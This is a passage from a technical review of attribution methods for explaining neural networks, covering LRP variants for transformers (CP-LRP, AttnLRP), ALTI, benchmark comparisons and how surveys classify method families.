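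### Combining attention with contributions and gradients

ALTI keeps rollout's multiplication but replaces the attention weights with estimated contributions. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, write the output y_i of a whole attention block, including its residual connection and normalisation, as a sum of vectors t_ij, one for each token j, plus constants. A token's share depends on how close its vector comes to the output:

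c_ij ∝ max(0, ‖y_i‖ − ‖y_i − t_ij‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries, and ALTI scales the shares for each i so that they sum to 1. For the two tokens that contributed 0.09 and 0.5, the shares are 15% and 85%, the same as under LRP-0. Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI on three models and four datasets by deleting words in order of importance. It outperformed the gradient methods throughout, by a small margin on short sentences and a clear one on long reviews.

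ALTI still gives the same scores for every class. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, made the result depend on the class by borrowing from two other families. They use LRP to assign relevance to the attention weights and multiply that relevance by the gradient of the class score with respect to the weights. They then keep the positive part and combine the layers as in rollout. Their follow-up, *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2021), drops LRP and multiplies the attention weights by their gradients alone. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, object that the 2020 method does not conserve relevance within the attention layer and restores the total only by rescaling afterwards.

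### Propagation rules for transformers

LRP needed new rules for transformers because they multiply and divide values that all depend on the input. For these operations, the scores from gradient × input, which LRP-0 matches in ReLU networks, do not sum to the output. They sum to twice the output for a product of two values, and to about zero for normalisation, which divides a vector by its own spread. In the simplified case y = x1/(x1 + x2) at (2, 1), y is 2/3 but the scores are 2/9 and −2/9. They sum to zero because scaling both inputs by the same positive number leaves y unchanged.

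*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) restores conservation by treating parts of the forward pass as constants. With the denominator fixed at 3, the same case gives (2/3, 0), which adds up to the output. The method also treats the attention weights as constants, so all the relevance goes to the values and none to the queries and keys. Later papers call it CP-LRP, for conservative propagation. It explains what information a head collected but not why the head attended where it did.

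AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, sends relevance through the attention weights as well:

| Operation | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight times value | all relevance to the value | half to each |
| Softmax | no relevance | gradient × input |
| Query times key | no relevance | half to each |
| Normalisation | spread held constant | spread held constant |

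The softmax rule gives the raw score z_i the relevance

R(z_i) = z_i·(R(α_i) − α_i·Σ_k R(α_k))

In the example with contributions of 0.09 and 0.5, the two attention weights get half, 0.045 and 0.25. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 could come from raw scores of about 2.2 and 0, and the rule then gives these raw scores −0.48 and 0. The negative sign makes sense, because more attention to the first token, whose value is small, would lower the output. But the total has changed from 0.295 to −0.48, so the rule does not conserve relevance. Arras and colleagues defend it by comparing softmax to a layer with a bias, since its outputs are positive even when all the raw scores are zero. The rule also divides relevance somewhat arbitrarily. Raw scores of 1.1 and −1.1 produce the same attention weights, but each would get −0.24.

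Arras and colleagues also prove that software can compute both CP-LRP and AttnLRP as gradient × input on a slightly rewritten network. To halve the relevance of a product ab, for example, the program computes ab/2 normally and adds another ab/2 that it treats as a constant. This leaves the output unchanged but halves the derivative. This implementation ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the existing AttnLRP software. The result also makes propagation and gradient methods more alike, because they differ only in which parts of the network they hold constant or rescale.

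Transformers also need information about each token's position, since attention on its own ignores word order. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier LRP methods assigned no relevance to this information. In some models, a position vector P is added to the token's own vector E, and the paper's method gives the position a fraction P/(P + E) of the relevance of each entry in the sum. Many current models instead rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the position. Position then gets relevance only if the queries and keys do, so the method builds on AttnLRP, which assigns relevance to both.

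With Llama 3 8B answering multiple-choice questions, AttnLRP scored 0.365 on a perturbation test, the position scores alone 0.374, and the two together 0.377. Position alone does surprisingly well, perhaps partly because, in this kind of model, the method takes the relevance of a position directly from the rotated query and key, which also depend on the token. On photographs, the combined method was better at identifying unimportant regions, but in half of the comparisons it was worse than AttnLRP at identifying the most important ones.

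### Tests on transformers in 2025

Arras and colleagues compared several of these methods on about 29,000 sentences in which a language model had to choose between a singular and a plural verb. Each method scored the tokens to explain the difference between the logits of the two verb forms, and the verb's subject counted as the correct explanation. The table shows how often the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens. ALTI-Logit, a 2023 extension of ALTI, divides the logit among the layers and traces the attention layers' shares back to the tokens.

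| Method | BERT base | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 0.867 | 0.885 | 0.690 | 0.614 |
| CP-LRP | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.823 | 0.690 | 0.747 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.779 | 0.884 | 0.885 |
| Gradient | 0.775 | 0.592 | 0.579 | 0.283 | 0.275 |
| Gradient × input | 0.292 | 0.262 | 0.321 | 0.365 | 0.377 |
| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.241 | 0.241 |

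The best method depends on the model. The plain gradient ties with AttnLRP on BERT base but is barely better than chance on Llama. Arras and colleagues cannot yet explain the differences, since the models have mostly similar components. Two of these researchers also helped develop AttnLRP, but it lost to other methods on GPT-2, which suggests that the comparison was fair. The test has a weakness because it uses grammar to determine the correct answer. A model might also use other clues to the verb's number, such as "these" before a noun, and a faithful method would then score lower for highlighting them.

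You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, used agreement with occlusion as their standard. They began by showing that AttnLRP's rule for products lacks implementation invariance, the property that two networks computing the same function receive the same attributions. With inputs of 2, 3 and 4, a program can compute the product, 24, in two ways:

```
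(x1·x2)·x3:   12 to x3, 6 each to x1 and x2    scores: (6, 6, 12)
x1·(x2·x3):   12 to x1, 6 each to x2 and x3    scores: (12, 6, 6)
```

Occlusion gives each input 24 in either order of multiplication, and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives each input 8. You et al. then built two versions of a small image network without softmax that differed only in the order of multiplication. AttnLRP's scores for the two versions had a correlation of 0.79, and both sets were nearly uncorrelated with occlusion scores (0.07 and −0.07).

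On BERT, CP-LRP agreed with occlusion more closely than AttnLRP did. For single sentences from film reviews, the correlations with occlusion were 0.52 for CP-LRP, 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.08 for rollout. For full reviews, CP-LRP and AttnLRP were almost level, at 0.26 and 0.25. Skipping the softmax rule helped most in the middle and later layers. You et al. suspect that the rule fails because it relies on the local slope of softmax, which may be a poor guide to what happens when a token is removed entirely.

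On BERT, AttnLRP was better than CP-LRP at finding the subject of a verb but worse at predicting the effects of occlusion. Both results can be right, because occlusion is unreliable when tokens interact or carry the same information. When You and colleagues deleted many tokens in order of relevance, AttnLRP did slightly better on the single sentences and CP-LRP on the full reviews.

Methods that use only attention weights also vary widely. In *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 350 questions whose answers appear in an accompanying text, and measured how highly each method ranked the answer's tokens. Rollout scored 0.147, not much better than the 0.113 for random scores, while AttnLRP scored 0.565. Their own method, MACS, scored 0.601, although like rollout it uses only attention weights. MACS takes the largest weight that any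 head gives to an input token in each layer and multiplies these weights across the layers, so a token needs strong attention throughout the network to score highly. The margins of error of MACS and AttnLRP overlap. The task also probably suits attention-based methods, since the model can answer by copying words from the text.

### A component rather than a mechanism

Methods from every other family work on attention, so if "attention-based" covers all of them, it names a component of the model rather than a way of computing attribution scores. CP-LRP and AttnLRP propagate relevance through attention, and the method of Chefer, Gur and Wolf multiplies attention by gradients. AtMan, also in the comparison by Lan and colleagues, perturbs the raw attention scores before softmax and measures the effect on the output. *LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) applies Integrated Gradients to the attention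 and feed-forward parts of a layer and chains the results as LRP does.

The label could instead apply only to methods that use nothing but attention weights, such as raw attention, rollout, flow and MACS. These methods all assume that more attention means a larger contribution, which can fail, as the tokens with values of 0.1 and 5 show. But they work differently. Rollout adds up all the routes through the network, while MACS follows only the strongest link in each layer. On the same model and questions, rollout scored close to random and MACS scored level with AttnLRP.

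## Which families do the surveys name, and on what principle?

The usual four families are propagation, gradient, perturbation and attention methods, but surveys name anywhere from two to seven and disagree about how to group methods. Some group them by what the software does or how much of the model the user can see. Others group them by the part of the network they use, their formulas or their assumptions. It is useful to compare how surveys classify LRP, because it runs backward like a gradient method but doesn't use the gradient.

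### Altering the input or working backward

The most common division is still the one Ancona and colleagues made in 2017, between methods that alter the input and methods that work backward from the output. It sorts methods by how they run, so anyone who knows a method's procedure can place it. LRP goes in the backward group with the plain gradient, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients. Das and Rad kept the same two groups in a broad 2020 survey of explainable AI, but as only one of three ways to sort methods. The other two are by whether a method explains one prediction or the whole model, and by whether it works on a finished model or has to be part of the model's design.

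Other authors make the same division but base it on the access a method needs. Kim and colleagues separate methods that need only inputs and outputs, such as LIME and RISE, from gradient methods, which use the model's internals and in their scheme include LRP and guided backpropagation. *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* (2022) also separates gradient methods, which need the model's parameters, from perturbation methods, which need only forward passes.

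Sorting by procedure and sorting by access usually produce the same two groups, but methods that search for one good mask are an exception. They belong with occlusion by procedure because they alter the input, but with saliency by access because they use gradients to improve the mask. Access also has more than two levels. Ordinary training software automatically computes the derivatives for Integrated Gradients, while LRP also needs every layer's activations and a rule for each type of layer.

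*Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* also distinguishes gradient methods from perturbation methods by purpose. According to the survey, gradient methods quantify what each feature contributes, while perturbation methods explain how the prediction changes when features change, and so are better suited to sensitivity analysis. This contrast is hard to defend because the plain gradient itself measures sensitivity, and Shapley values, which come from perturbing the input, divide the whole output into contributions.

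*Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still uses the two-way division. Its examples of perturbation methods include permutation feature importance, which shuffles one feature's values across a dataset and measures the effect on the model's accuracy. Each feature gets one score for the whole model, so the perturbation group here mixes local and global methods.

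LRP has always been hard to place in a two-way scheme. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on gradient methods for image classifiers, divides attribution methods into gradient and perturbation methods. It puts LRP, deep Taylor decomposition and DeepLIFT under the gradient heading, in a separate part called "attribution propagation", which it describes as an alternative to calculating gradients. It includes these methods because they have a proven link to gradient × input.

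The link holds for LRP-ε in ReLU networks but not for the z⁺ rule, so it is narrower than the tutorial suggests. In a ReLU network, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule is guaranteed to be equivalent to gradient × input only with a zero baseline and no biases, though Nielsen and colleagues also call these two methods equivalent.

### Separating rules from gradients

Samek and Müller, two of LRP's developers, made propagation a separate group in a 2019 overview. They distinguished methods that fit a simple surrogate model, methods that perturb the input and methods that propagate the prediction through the network's structure. A further group, meta-explanations, contains methods that look for patterns across the explanations of many predictions. In a 2021 review with three co-authors, they listed surrogates, occlusion, gradient methods and LRP, splitting the propagation group into the last two.

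*Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) reports a similar division into perturbation, backpropagation, gradient and surrogate methods. Here "backpropagation" covers only methods with "custom rules and quantities instead of gradients", such as DeepLIFT, whereas Ancona and colleagues also used the word for gradient methods. Readers therefore have to check which meaning an author intends.

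Wang and colleagues also name four branches: perturbation, surrogate, decomposition and gradient methods. LRP is a decomposition method. The name refers to the result, a division of the output into parts, rather than to the backward pass that produces it. Taken literally, it would also cover Integrated Gradients, whose scores add up to the change in output. Zhao and colleagues use the same four branches in a 2024 survey of large language models and treat attention separately. They first divide the subject by whether people fine-tune the model for one task or prompt it.

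Surrogate and perturbation methods overlap. LIME and RISE both run the network on masked copies of the input, and LIME differs mainly in fitting a linear model to the results. KernelSHAP also fits a linear model, but its scores are Shapley values, which a user can also estimate without fitting a model. Shapley values therefore count as a surrogate explanation or a perturbation result depending on how the software estimates them.

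Gradient methods are the subject of the review by Wang and colleagues, and they divide them further into four groups:

- Vanilla gradients come from a single backward pass. The group includes saliency, gradient × input and Grad-CAM, and also deconvolution and guided backpropagation, which alter the pass at the ReLUs.
- Integrated gradients accumulate gradients along a path from a baseline to the input.
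- Bias gradients also count what the network's biases contribute and distribute it to the input features.
- Denoising methods add noise to the input to clean up the heatmap, as SmoothGrad does.

Denoising supplements other methods rather than replacing them. Wang and colleagues say that it improves almost all gradient explanations, so a user could apply it to Integrated Gradients, and the combined method would belong to two groups.

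The vanilla group is also broader than its name suggests, since it includes RectGrad, which passes a signal back through a ReLU only if the signal times the neuron's activation exceeds a threshold. The user sets this threshold as a percentile of the products in that layer. In the example network at (2, 1), the products are 1·3 = 3 for h1 and 2·1 = 2 for h2. A threshold of 2.5 blocks the signal at h2, and the inputs receive (1, 1) instead of the derivatives (3, −1). This differs considerably from the unaltered gradient because h2 was active and contributed 2 of the 5 units of output.

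### What the user receives

A survey can also sort methods by the kind of explanation a user gets. *Explainable Deep Learning* (Ras, Xie and colleagues, 2022) is a field guide for newcomers that covers only foundational methods, meaning those that people often use or that introduced an idea later work builds on. It divides these into visualization, distillation and intrinsic methods. Visualization highlights the parts of an input that influenced the output. Distillation trains a simpler, readable model to imitate the network. Intrinsic methods design the network itself to produce an explanation along with its prediction.

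This scheme divides visualization methods into backpropagation methods, which include LRP, DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM, and perturbation methods, which include occlusion. LIME and SHAP (Lundberg and Lee's Shapley-based methods) are distillation methods. Attention is intrinsic because the network computes the attention weights as part of its prediction.

The division is practical for someone who has not yet trained a model, since only that person can still choose an intrinsic method. It is less helpful for comparing attribution methods. It separates SHAP from occlusion, although occlusion uses three of the four outputs that exact Shapley values need on the example network. It also groups attribution methods with methods that have a different purpose. Activation maximization, which is in the same branch as LRP, searches for an input that maximizes a chosen neuron's activation,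 and Ras and colleagues note that it does not lend itself to explaining individual predictions.

Their description of the branch also fits LRP poorly. They define backpropagation methods as those that evaluate the gradient signals passed from output to input during training. LRP runs on a trained network and uses its own rules instead of the gradient.

### The part of the model that a method reads

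*A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) covers image models and sorts methods by the internal signals they use. Model-agnostic methods use none. Activation-based methods rely mainly on the outputs of neurons inside the network, and backpropagation methods take the gradient all the way back to the input. The survey classes LRP, DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM as activation-based, although Grad-CAM also uses gradients, which it takes back only to a hidden layer. Integrated Gradients and other path methods form a subgroup of the backpropagation methods.

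How far the gradient travels is a clear test for Grad-CAM, and it predicts that the heatmap will be coarse. The test does not help much with LRP, because relevance reaches the input and LRP's heatmaps can be as fine as those of any gradient method. LRP is in the activation group only because its rules multiply weights by activations at every layer.

*The Explainability of Transformers* (Fantozzi and Naldi, 2024) sorts methods for explaining transformers by the components they use to explain the output. Fantozzi and Naldi analysed 95 of the 279 papers they found in a Scopus search on explainability and transformers. An earlier survey of image transformers had used five classes, including attention-based methods, pruning-based methods and a class for tasks other than classification. Fantozzi and Naldi objected that these classes mix how the method works with what task the model performs.

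Their own classes are activation, attention, gradient and perturbation, and pairs of these. They class LRP as an activation method. They class DeepLIFT as both activation and perturbation, because they regard its baseline as a perturbed input, and Integrated Gradients as both gradient and perturbation, presumably for the same reason. The 2021 method of Chefer, Gur and Wolf, which multiplies attention weights by their gradients, is classed as both attention and gradient.

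Pairs of labels suit methods with mixed origins, since a single label would leave out one of the ingredients. But the labels are not consistent. The 2020 method of Chefer, Gur and Wolf uses LRP, attention and gradients, yet it is listed under activation plus attention. Grad-CAM multiplies activations by averaged gradients, yet it is listed under gradient alone. The criteria are also still mixed, because perturbation is something a user does to the input, not a component of a transformer.

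*Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods by the architecture of the language model. Encoder-only models such as BERT process a whole text in both directions. Decoder-only models such as Llama predict each token from the ones before it, and encoder-decoder models process the input with one part and generate the output with another. The survey's summary table has 24 entries, eight for each architecture, but only six are feature attribution methods. The rest include probing, which trains a small classifier on a model's internal vectors to see what they encode, and prompting the model to write out its reasoning.

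LRP is not among the 24 entries. SHAP appears in two adaptations, TransSHAP for encoder-only models and TextGenSHAP for encoder-decoder models, so the scheme separates two versions of the same idea. AttnLRP would also need more than one place, since Arras and colleagues ran it on BERT, which is encoder-only, and on GPT-2 and Llama, which are decoder-only.

Palikhe and colleagues defend the principle by arguing that each architecture processes information differently and needs its own explanations. Tests by Arras and colleagues give this some support, since the plain gradient did far better on BERT base than on Llama. But GPT-2 and Llama are both decoder-only, and the method that did best on GPT-2 XL came last of the three specialised methods on the larger Llama model. Sorting methods by only three architectures doesn't capture such differences between models with the same architecture.

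### Seven families by formula

In August 2025, Deng and colleagues defined every family with a formula. They point out that most earlier categories had been used for years without a formal definition. Their survey is about the theory of attribution, and a formula lets a theorist state exactly what a proof covers.

| Family | Scores | Examples | What differs within the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified gradient | a_i = ∂ᴹf/∂x_i | plain gradient, SmoothGrad, deconvolution, guided backpropagation | how the method changes the derivative |
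| Gradient × input | a_i = E[∂f/∂x_i]·(x_i − b_i) | gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM | the baseline and the points in the average |
| Layer-wise backpropagation | a = M⁽¹⁾·M⁽²⁾·…·M⁽ᴸ⁾·y | LRP, deep Taylor decomposition, DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP | the matrices M |
| Perturbation | a_i = Σ_S w_S·[F(x_{S∪i}) − F(x_S)] | occlusion, prediction difference analysis, Shapley values, RISE | the weights w_S and the replacement values |
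| Influential subset | the set S whose removal lowers the output most, minus penalties | optimised masks | the penalty on the mask's shape |
| Local surrogate | coefficients of a simple model fitted near x | LIME and its variants | how the method stabilises its sampling |
| Attention | a = Aggregate(W_A) | raw attention weights | how the method combines the weights |

Here ∂ᴹ is a derivative computed with altered backpropagation rules, b is the baseline, and E is an average, for example over a path. Each M holds the fractions of relevance that pass from one layer to the one below, and y is the vector of outputs. F(x_S) is the average output when the method keeps the features in S and replaces the others, and W_A is the set of attention matrices.

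A good formula reduces the difference between two methods to a few numbers. In the perturbation family, a feature's score is a weighted average of the changes it makes when added to different sets of other features. With two inputs there are only two such sets, the empty set and the set containing the other input. Occlusion gives them weights of 0 and 1, and the Shapley value gives them ½ and ½:

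```
x1 adds 6 to the empty set and 4 to {x2}
x2 adds 1 to the empty set and −1 to {x1}

occlusion:   x1 = 0·6 + 1·4 = 4       x2 = 0·1 + 1·(−1) = −1
Shapley:     x1 = ½·6 + ½·4 = 5       x2 = ½·1 + ½·(−1) =  0
```

The two methods are otherwise the same, including the zero baseline, so when they disagree about x2, the cause is how much weight each gives to the case where x1 is absent.

Some members do not quite fit their family's formula. The perturbation formula must give a score of zero to any feature the network ignores, because adding that feature never changes the output. RISE gives such a feature the average output over the masks that kept it, which is usually not zero, so it matches the formula only with the overall average subtracted from every score. The gradient × input formula multiplies each input by its own derivative, while Grad-CAM multiplies the channels of a hidden layer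 by averaged derivatives, so the formula applies only if the channels count as the inputs.

The attention formula excludes very little, because "Aggregate" can stand for rollout's matrix product, MACS's chain of largest weights or any other way of combining attention matrices. A theorem about the layer-wise family can use the fact that its scores are a product of matrices, but the attention formula provides no comparable property.

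Deng and colleagues call the seven families "distinct and orthogonal", which is too strong as a description of the formulas. Ordinary backpropagation is also a product of matrices, with derivatives as the entries. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation only set some of the signals to zero, so for any given input they are products of matrices too. Most of the modified gradient family therefore satisfies the layer-wise formula. RectGrad differs from guided backpropagation only in what it blocks at each ReLU, but guided backpropagation is in the modified gradient family and RectGrad is in the layer-wise family with LRP.

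The families therefore depend on both a method's formula and its original design philosophy, as Deng and colleagues call it, which is a matter of history. Deng and colleagues recognize that the formulas overlap, and they derive a second set of families by rewriting methods in one another's terms, as a later section describes.

### Five choices in place of families

Sarpong and Commey organised their July 2026 survey around the choices built into a method, which users often don't notice. The survey draws on 105 works and covers local scores meant to add up to the prediction. It treats other kinds of explanation as boundary cases, such as Anchors, which returns a rule instead of scores. As long as the rule holds, the prediction very probably stays the same.

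The table lists the five choices and the question each one settles. The scores are for the example network at (2, 1), and in each row only that row's choice changes.

| Choice | Question | Effect on the example network |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does it mean for a feature to be absent? | Shapley values are (5, 0) if an absent input becomes zero. They are equal if x2 is always half of x1 in the data and the method infers the absent input from the other one. |
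| Reference | What is the input compared with? | Integrated Gradients gives (6, −1) from the baseline (0, 0) and (0, −1) from (2, 0). |
| Path | Which route leads from the baseline to the input? | The straight line gives (6, −1). Raising x2 first and then x1 gives (4, 1). |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as nearby? | LIME gives (5, 0) if all masked copies count equally, and about (4.67, −0.33) if the weight halves with each removed feature. |
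| Conservation rule | What does the method pass through the network, and how does it divide it? | LRP-0 gives (6, −1) and the z⁺ rule gives (4, 1). |

Each of the five can change the scores without changing the network or its prediction. In the path and conservation-rule rows, the change reverses the sign of x2's score.

A method can involve several choices. Integrated Gradients needs a reference and a path, and DeepLIFT needs a reference and a conservation rule. Listing these choices shows where two methods agree and where they differ, which a family name can hide. Deng and colleagues place Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT in different families, yet both give no credit to black pixels when the user picks a black reference.

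Sarpong and Commey still present the methods in four families: Shapley methods, path methods, gradient and backpropagation methods, and perturbation methods. Each family corresponds roughly to one or two of the choices. LRP is in the gradient and backpropagation family, with saliency, DeepLIFT, FullGrad, Grad-CAM and attention rollout. According to Sarpong and Commey, the methods in this family all depend on differentiability and take little computation. LRP does take little computation, but its z⁺ rule never takes a derivative.

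The five choices also have gaps and overlaps. The plain gradient involves none of them, unless an infinitely small neighbourhood of the input counts as a perturbation distribution. The value function and the perturbation distribution overlap, since both determine what replaces a missing feature. Sarpong and Commey acknowledge this by calling the replacement in perturbation methods a direct counterpart of the value function in Shapley methods.

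The principle they derive from these choices for interpreting disagreements has a more serious problem. It holds that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a value function, a baseline, a path and a perturbation distribution. This list omits the conservation rule. LRP-0 and the z⁺ rule do not differ in any of the four remaining choices, so the principle would treat their disagreement over the sign of x2 as information about the network, when it comes entirely from the propagation rule.

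Restoring the fifth choice solves this only if that choice includes how a rule divides relevance. Both rules pass back the same quantity and conserve its total, so neither the quantity nor conservation in the strict sense distinguishes them.

Sarpong and Commey argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions. Their central recommendation, which does not depend on these details, is that studies report the assumptions along with the heatmap, and they provide a ten-item checklist for doing so. To meet this standard, a study using LRP would have to name the rule for each layer, because "we used LRP" leaves open whether x2 raised or lowered the output.

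### The principles compared

The table lists the surveys by date and also includes the grouping by access from Kim and colleagues, which comes from a research paper.

| Source | Scope | Principle | Families | Place of LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancona and colleagues, 2017 | deep networks | procedure | backpropagation, perturbation | backpropagation |
| Samek and Müller, 2019 | explainable AI | procedure | surrogate, perturbation, propagation, meta-explanation | propagation |
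| Das and Rad, 2020 | explainable AI | procedure, alongside scope and usage | backpropagation, perturbation | backpropagation |
| Samek, Müller and co-authors, 2021 | deep networks | procedure | surrogate, occlusion, gradient, propagation | propagation |
| Nielsen and colleagues, 2021 | image classifiers | procedure | gradient, perturbation | gradient, in a separate part |
| Ras and colleagues, 2022 | deep networks | kind of explanation | visualization, distillation, intrinsic | visualization |
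| *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling*, 2023 | image models | internal signal | model-agnostic, activation, backpropagation | activation |
| Wang and colleagues, 2024 | gradient methods | procedure | perturbation, surrogate, decomposition, gradient | decomposition |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | language models | use of the model, then procedure | perturbation, surrogate, decomposition, gradient; attention separate | decomposition |
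| Fantozzi and Naldi, 2024 | transformers | component | activation, attention, gradient, perturbation, and pairs | activation |
| Palikhe and colleagues, 2025 | language models | architecture | encoder-only, decoder-only, encoder-decoder | not in the summary table |
| Deng and colleagues, 2025 | deep networks | formula | the seven families above | layer-wise backpropagation |
| Kim and colleagues, 2026 | image attribution | access | gradient, perturbation | gradient |
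| Sarpong and Commey, 2026 | local additive scores | assumptions | Shapley, path, gradient and backpropagation, perturbation | gradient and backpropagation |

None of these schemes groups methods by how they perform in tests. Each principle is useful for something else.

Access to the model is the first criterion to check, because it rules methods out. Someone who can only query a model through a web service can choose from occlusion, RISE, LIME and sampled Shapley values, but can't use any of the LRP rules. Access doesn't help in choosing among the methods that remain.

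A method's procedure matters most to the person implementing it, and it gives a rough idea of the running time. That estimate can be very rough, because Integrated Gradients needs many backward passes while DeepLIFT with one baseline needs one, and exact Shapley values usually need far more runs than occlusion.

Sorting by component or architecture helps someone who already has a model find methods that will run on it. A developer moving from an image network to a transformer, for example, learns that the old LRP software will need new rules for attention. Such lists go out of date as architectures change. The component also reveals little about what the scores mean, since rollout, AttnLRP and AtMan all work on attention but measure different things.

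A formula is the best basis for a proof, and it shows which settings differ between two methods, as the weights did for occlusion and Shapley values. It works best where it is specific, so it is more useful for the perturbation family than for the attention family.

For a reader with two conflicting heatmaps of the same prediction, the assumptions are the most useful thing to compare. If one analyst used a black baseline and the other a blurred photograph, they asked different questions, and both heatmaps may be right. If all the settings match and the software is correct, the scores should agree apart from sampling and rounding errors. But a family name seldom specifies the settings. "Integrated Gradients" specifies the straight path but not the baseline, and "LRP" does not specify the rule.

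## Why does the same method appear in different families?

Surveys that sort by different principles will place some methods differently. But surveys with nearly the same categories also disagree about where a method belongs, and two reviews of the surveys looked into why.

### Faults in ten taxonomies

Søgaard (2021), in *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks*, examined ten taxonomies and found that each was redundant, incomplete or inconsistent.

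A taxonomy is redundant if one label already implies another. For example, Das and Rad label methods as gradient or perturbation methods and also as intrinsic or post-hoc (applied to a trained model). All the gradient methods they cover are post-hoc, so the second label adds nothing. This is a minor fault, since an extra label does not put a method in the wrong family.

Some classifications are incomplete, so some methods fit no class. For example, Atanasova and colleagues sorted methods into gradient, perturbation and simplification classes in 2020, and attention rollout fits none of the three.

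Classifications are usually inconsistent because they mix sorting principles. Kotonya and Toni distinguish attention-based explanations, rule discovery and summarisation. Attention is a part of the network, while rules and summaries are forms of explanation, so a method that derives rules from attention weights belongs in two classes. In a review of Anders Søgaard's book *Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Zhang (2023) reports that Søgaard calls sorting methods by the form of their explanations the "method-form fallacy".

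Søgaard also objects to the intrinsic and post-hoc labels themselves. Post-hoc means after the prediction for a local method but after training for a global one. If someone trains a probing classifier during the last round of the model's training, it is unclear which label applies.

Six methods appeared in more than one of the ten taxonomies, and four of them received conflicting labels: LRP, LIME, influence functions (which score training examples), and TCAV (which measures a model's sensitivity to a concept such as stripes). DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM had consistent labels.

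This result has little bearing on the families in this report, because the conflicts are over whether a method is local or global and whether it is intrinsic or post-hoc. For example, LIME is local in most of the taxonomies, but Das and Rad classify it as both local and global. LIME explains one prediction at a time, although users can combine its explanations of many predictions into a summary of the model. Søgaard does mention one conflict over families, in which Das and Rad treat LIME as a perturbation method while Atanasova and colleagues treat it as a simplification method.

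### Forward or backward, local or global

Søgaard's own taxonomy classifies each method as either global or local, and as either backward or forward. A method is global if it includes an inductive function, which fits new parameters by minimising an objective over the model and a sample of inputs. It is backward if it passes gradients, relevance or similar quantities back through the network.

| | Forward | Backward |
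|---|---|---|
| Local | attention weights, rollout, flow, LIME | gradients, Integrated Gradients, LRP, deep Taylor decomposition, DeepLIFT |
| Global | probing classifiers, TCAV | sparse training, networks with binary weights |

This classification ends the dispute over whether LRP is a gradient method by putting the propagation and gradient families in the same class. Attention and perturbation methods also share a class, forward methods, but the book then divides that class by what the methods use. Chrysostomou (2022), another review of the book *Explainable Natural Language Processing*, lists attention weights under intermediate representations and LIME under discrete outputs.

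LIME fits the weights of a linear model by minimising an error, which makes it global by the paper's definition, yet Søgaard lists it as local. The book's definition, under which a method is global only if it relies on a sample of representative inputs, works better here because LIME makes its sample by masking a single input. Optimised masks are also global by the paper's definition, even though each mask explains only one photograph.

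The paper has the better definition for Grad-CAM. It counts a method as backward if any part of it is backward, and Grad-CAM qualifies because it uses derivatives as well as activations. According to Zhang, the book requires a backward method to rely "solely" on quantities from backward passes, which would make Grad-CAM a forward method. Read strictly, this requirement would also exclude LRP, whose rules use activations from the forward pass, but the book covers LRP in its chapter on local backward methods.

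The paper's definition also classifies gradient-weighted attention as backward and rollout as forward. The methods of Chefer, Gur and Wolf are therefore clearly backward, but that label doesn't show how much they share with rollout, including the way they combine the layers.

Søgaard argues that no method in one of the four classes can be equivalent to a method in another, which would save researchers from looking for such equivalences. This is true of the methods' procedures, but methods from different classes can still return the same score. For example, a forward method can run the example network at (2, 1) and (2.01, 1), which gives 5 and 5.03. Dividing the difference by 0.01 gives 3, exactly the derivative for x1 that a backward method computes.

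He also concludes that only global methods can be unfaithful, because local methods compute quantities without imitating the model. This conclusion depends on a narrow definition of faithfulness as how well fitted parameters reproduce the model's behaviour. By that definition, LRP-0 and the z⁺ rule are both faithful even though they give x2's score different signs, so the definition doesn't help a user decide which score to trust.

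### Four ways to build a taxonomy

Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, compared eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 and found four approaches to classifying methods. Some papers sort methods by how they work, and others by the result they produce, such as feature scores or a simpler model. A third group labels each method on several dimensions, such as whether it is local or global. The rest mix these approaches.

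The mixed taxonomies typically end in four classes: simplification, feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation. LIME belongs to all four because it fits a simpler model, scores features, can display the scores as a picture and explains one prediction. Speith advises caution with these taxonomies because their diagrams make the classes look mutually exclusive.

Some disagreements are only about terminology. Different papers put LIME under "surrogate model", "explanation by simplification" or "feature importance". The first two name the same category, while the third describes LIME's output and is compatible with both.

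Other disagreements are harder to explain. McDermid and colleagues class DeepLIFT as a perturbation method and Integrated Gradients as a gradient method, while Samek and Müller class Integrated Gradients as a local perturbation method and DeepLIFT as a method that uses the model's structure. DeepLIFT's labels therefore conflict here, although they were consistent in Søgaard's comparison.

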